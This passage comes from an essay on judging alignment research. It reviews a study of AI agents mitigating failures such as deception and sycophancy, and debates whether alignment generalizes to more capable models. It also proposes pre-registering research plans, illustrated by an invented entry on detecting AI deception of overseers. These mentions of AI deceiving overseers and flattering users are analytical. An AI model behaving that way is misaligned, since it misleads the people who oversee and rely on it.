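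In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Chen and colleagues chose problems with public benchmarks, partly because success on them is measurable, and set aside harder tasks such as getting an AI to reveal what it knows. Wentworth could fairly call this working under the streetlight, but they were open about the choice and gave their reasons. One reason was safety, since an automated researcher's mistakes might go unnoticed on problems that people find hard to judge.

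Lindsey, who is less optimistic, reported in December that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. These findings are compatible, since a few methods can generalize well even if most don't. All three come from Anthropic or its fellowship program, so they are not independent samples of the field.

They also don't test Soares's main prediction, that good behavior will stop carrying over when AI systems become much more capable. A model 4.7 times as large as another may not be different enough to show this. If every encouraging result on existing models is compatible with his view, he and others who hold it could say which result on the next generation would change their minds.

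### What researchers could record now

Future historians will have a much easier time judging these programs if researchers write down their plans today. The catalog entry on reverse engineering already brings together names, a staffing estimate, published critiques and results. A fair count would also need the kind of information in this invented entry, dated before the work begins:

| Item | Example |
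|---|---|
| Core problem | Detect when a highly capable AI is deceiving its overseers |
| First target | Find activations that reveal lying in three current models |
| Why this should help | More capable models will represent lying in a similar way |
| Early test of that assumption | Try the same method on the next model without adjusting it |
| Will it stay useful if AI is built differently? | Probably only if the new systems have similar activations |
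| Forecast | The team gives a 15% chance of reaching the core problem by 2036; a critic gives 2% |
| Resources | Four people and $1.2 million a year |
| Reason to stop | The method fails on two new models in a row |

The forecasts need a clear test for success, and someone other than the team should judge the result. Critics should record their forecasts too. Otherwise a critic can predict that everything will fail and get credit for the failures without anyone counting the wrong predictions.

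When a team stops, it should record the date, what it had spent and why it stopped. MIRI's three possible explanations are a good model because they show what its leaders didn't know. Its budget is less helpful. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, but a historian would need to know how much of that went to the research that failed.

People who work alone on a core problem and soon quit could use a ten-minute public form to record what they tried and where they got stuck. Funders could also ask applicants about earlier attempts and make clear that an honest failure won't count against them.

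Some teams have good reasons to keep their research secret. They could still publish a cryptographic hash of their plan, a short code that reveals nothing useful about the document but lets anyone check later that it hasn't changed. But a team could hash ten plans and reveal only the one that worked. An independent registry could prevent that by numbering the hashes and setting a date for revealing all the plans, so historians would at least know how many were missing.
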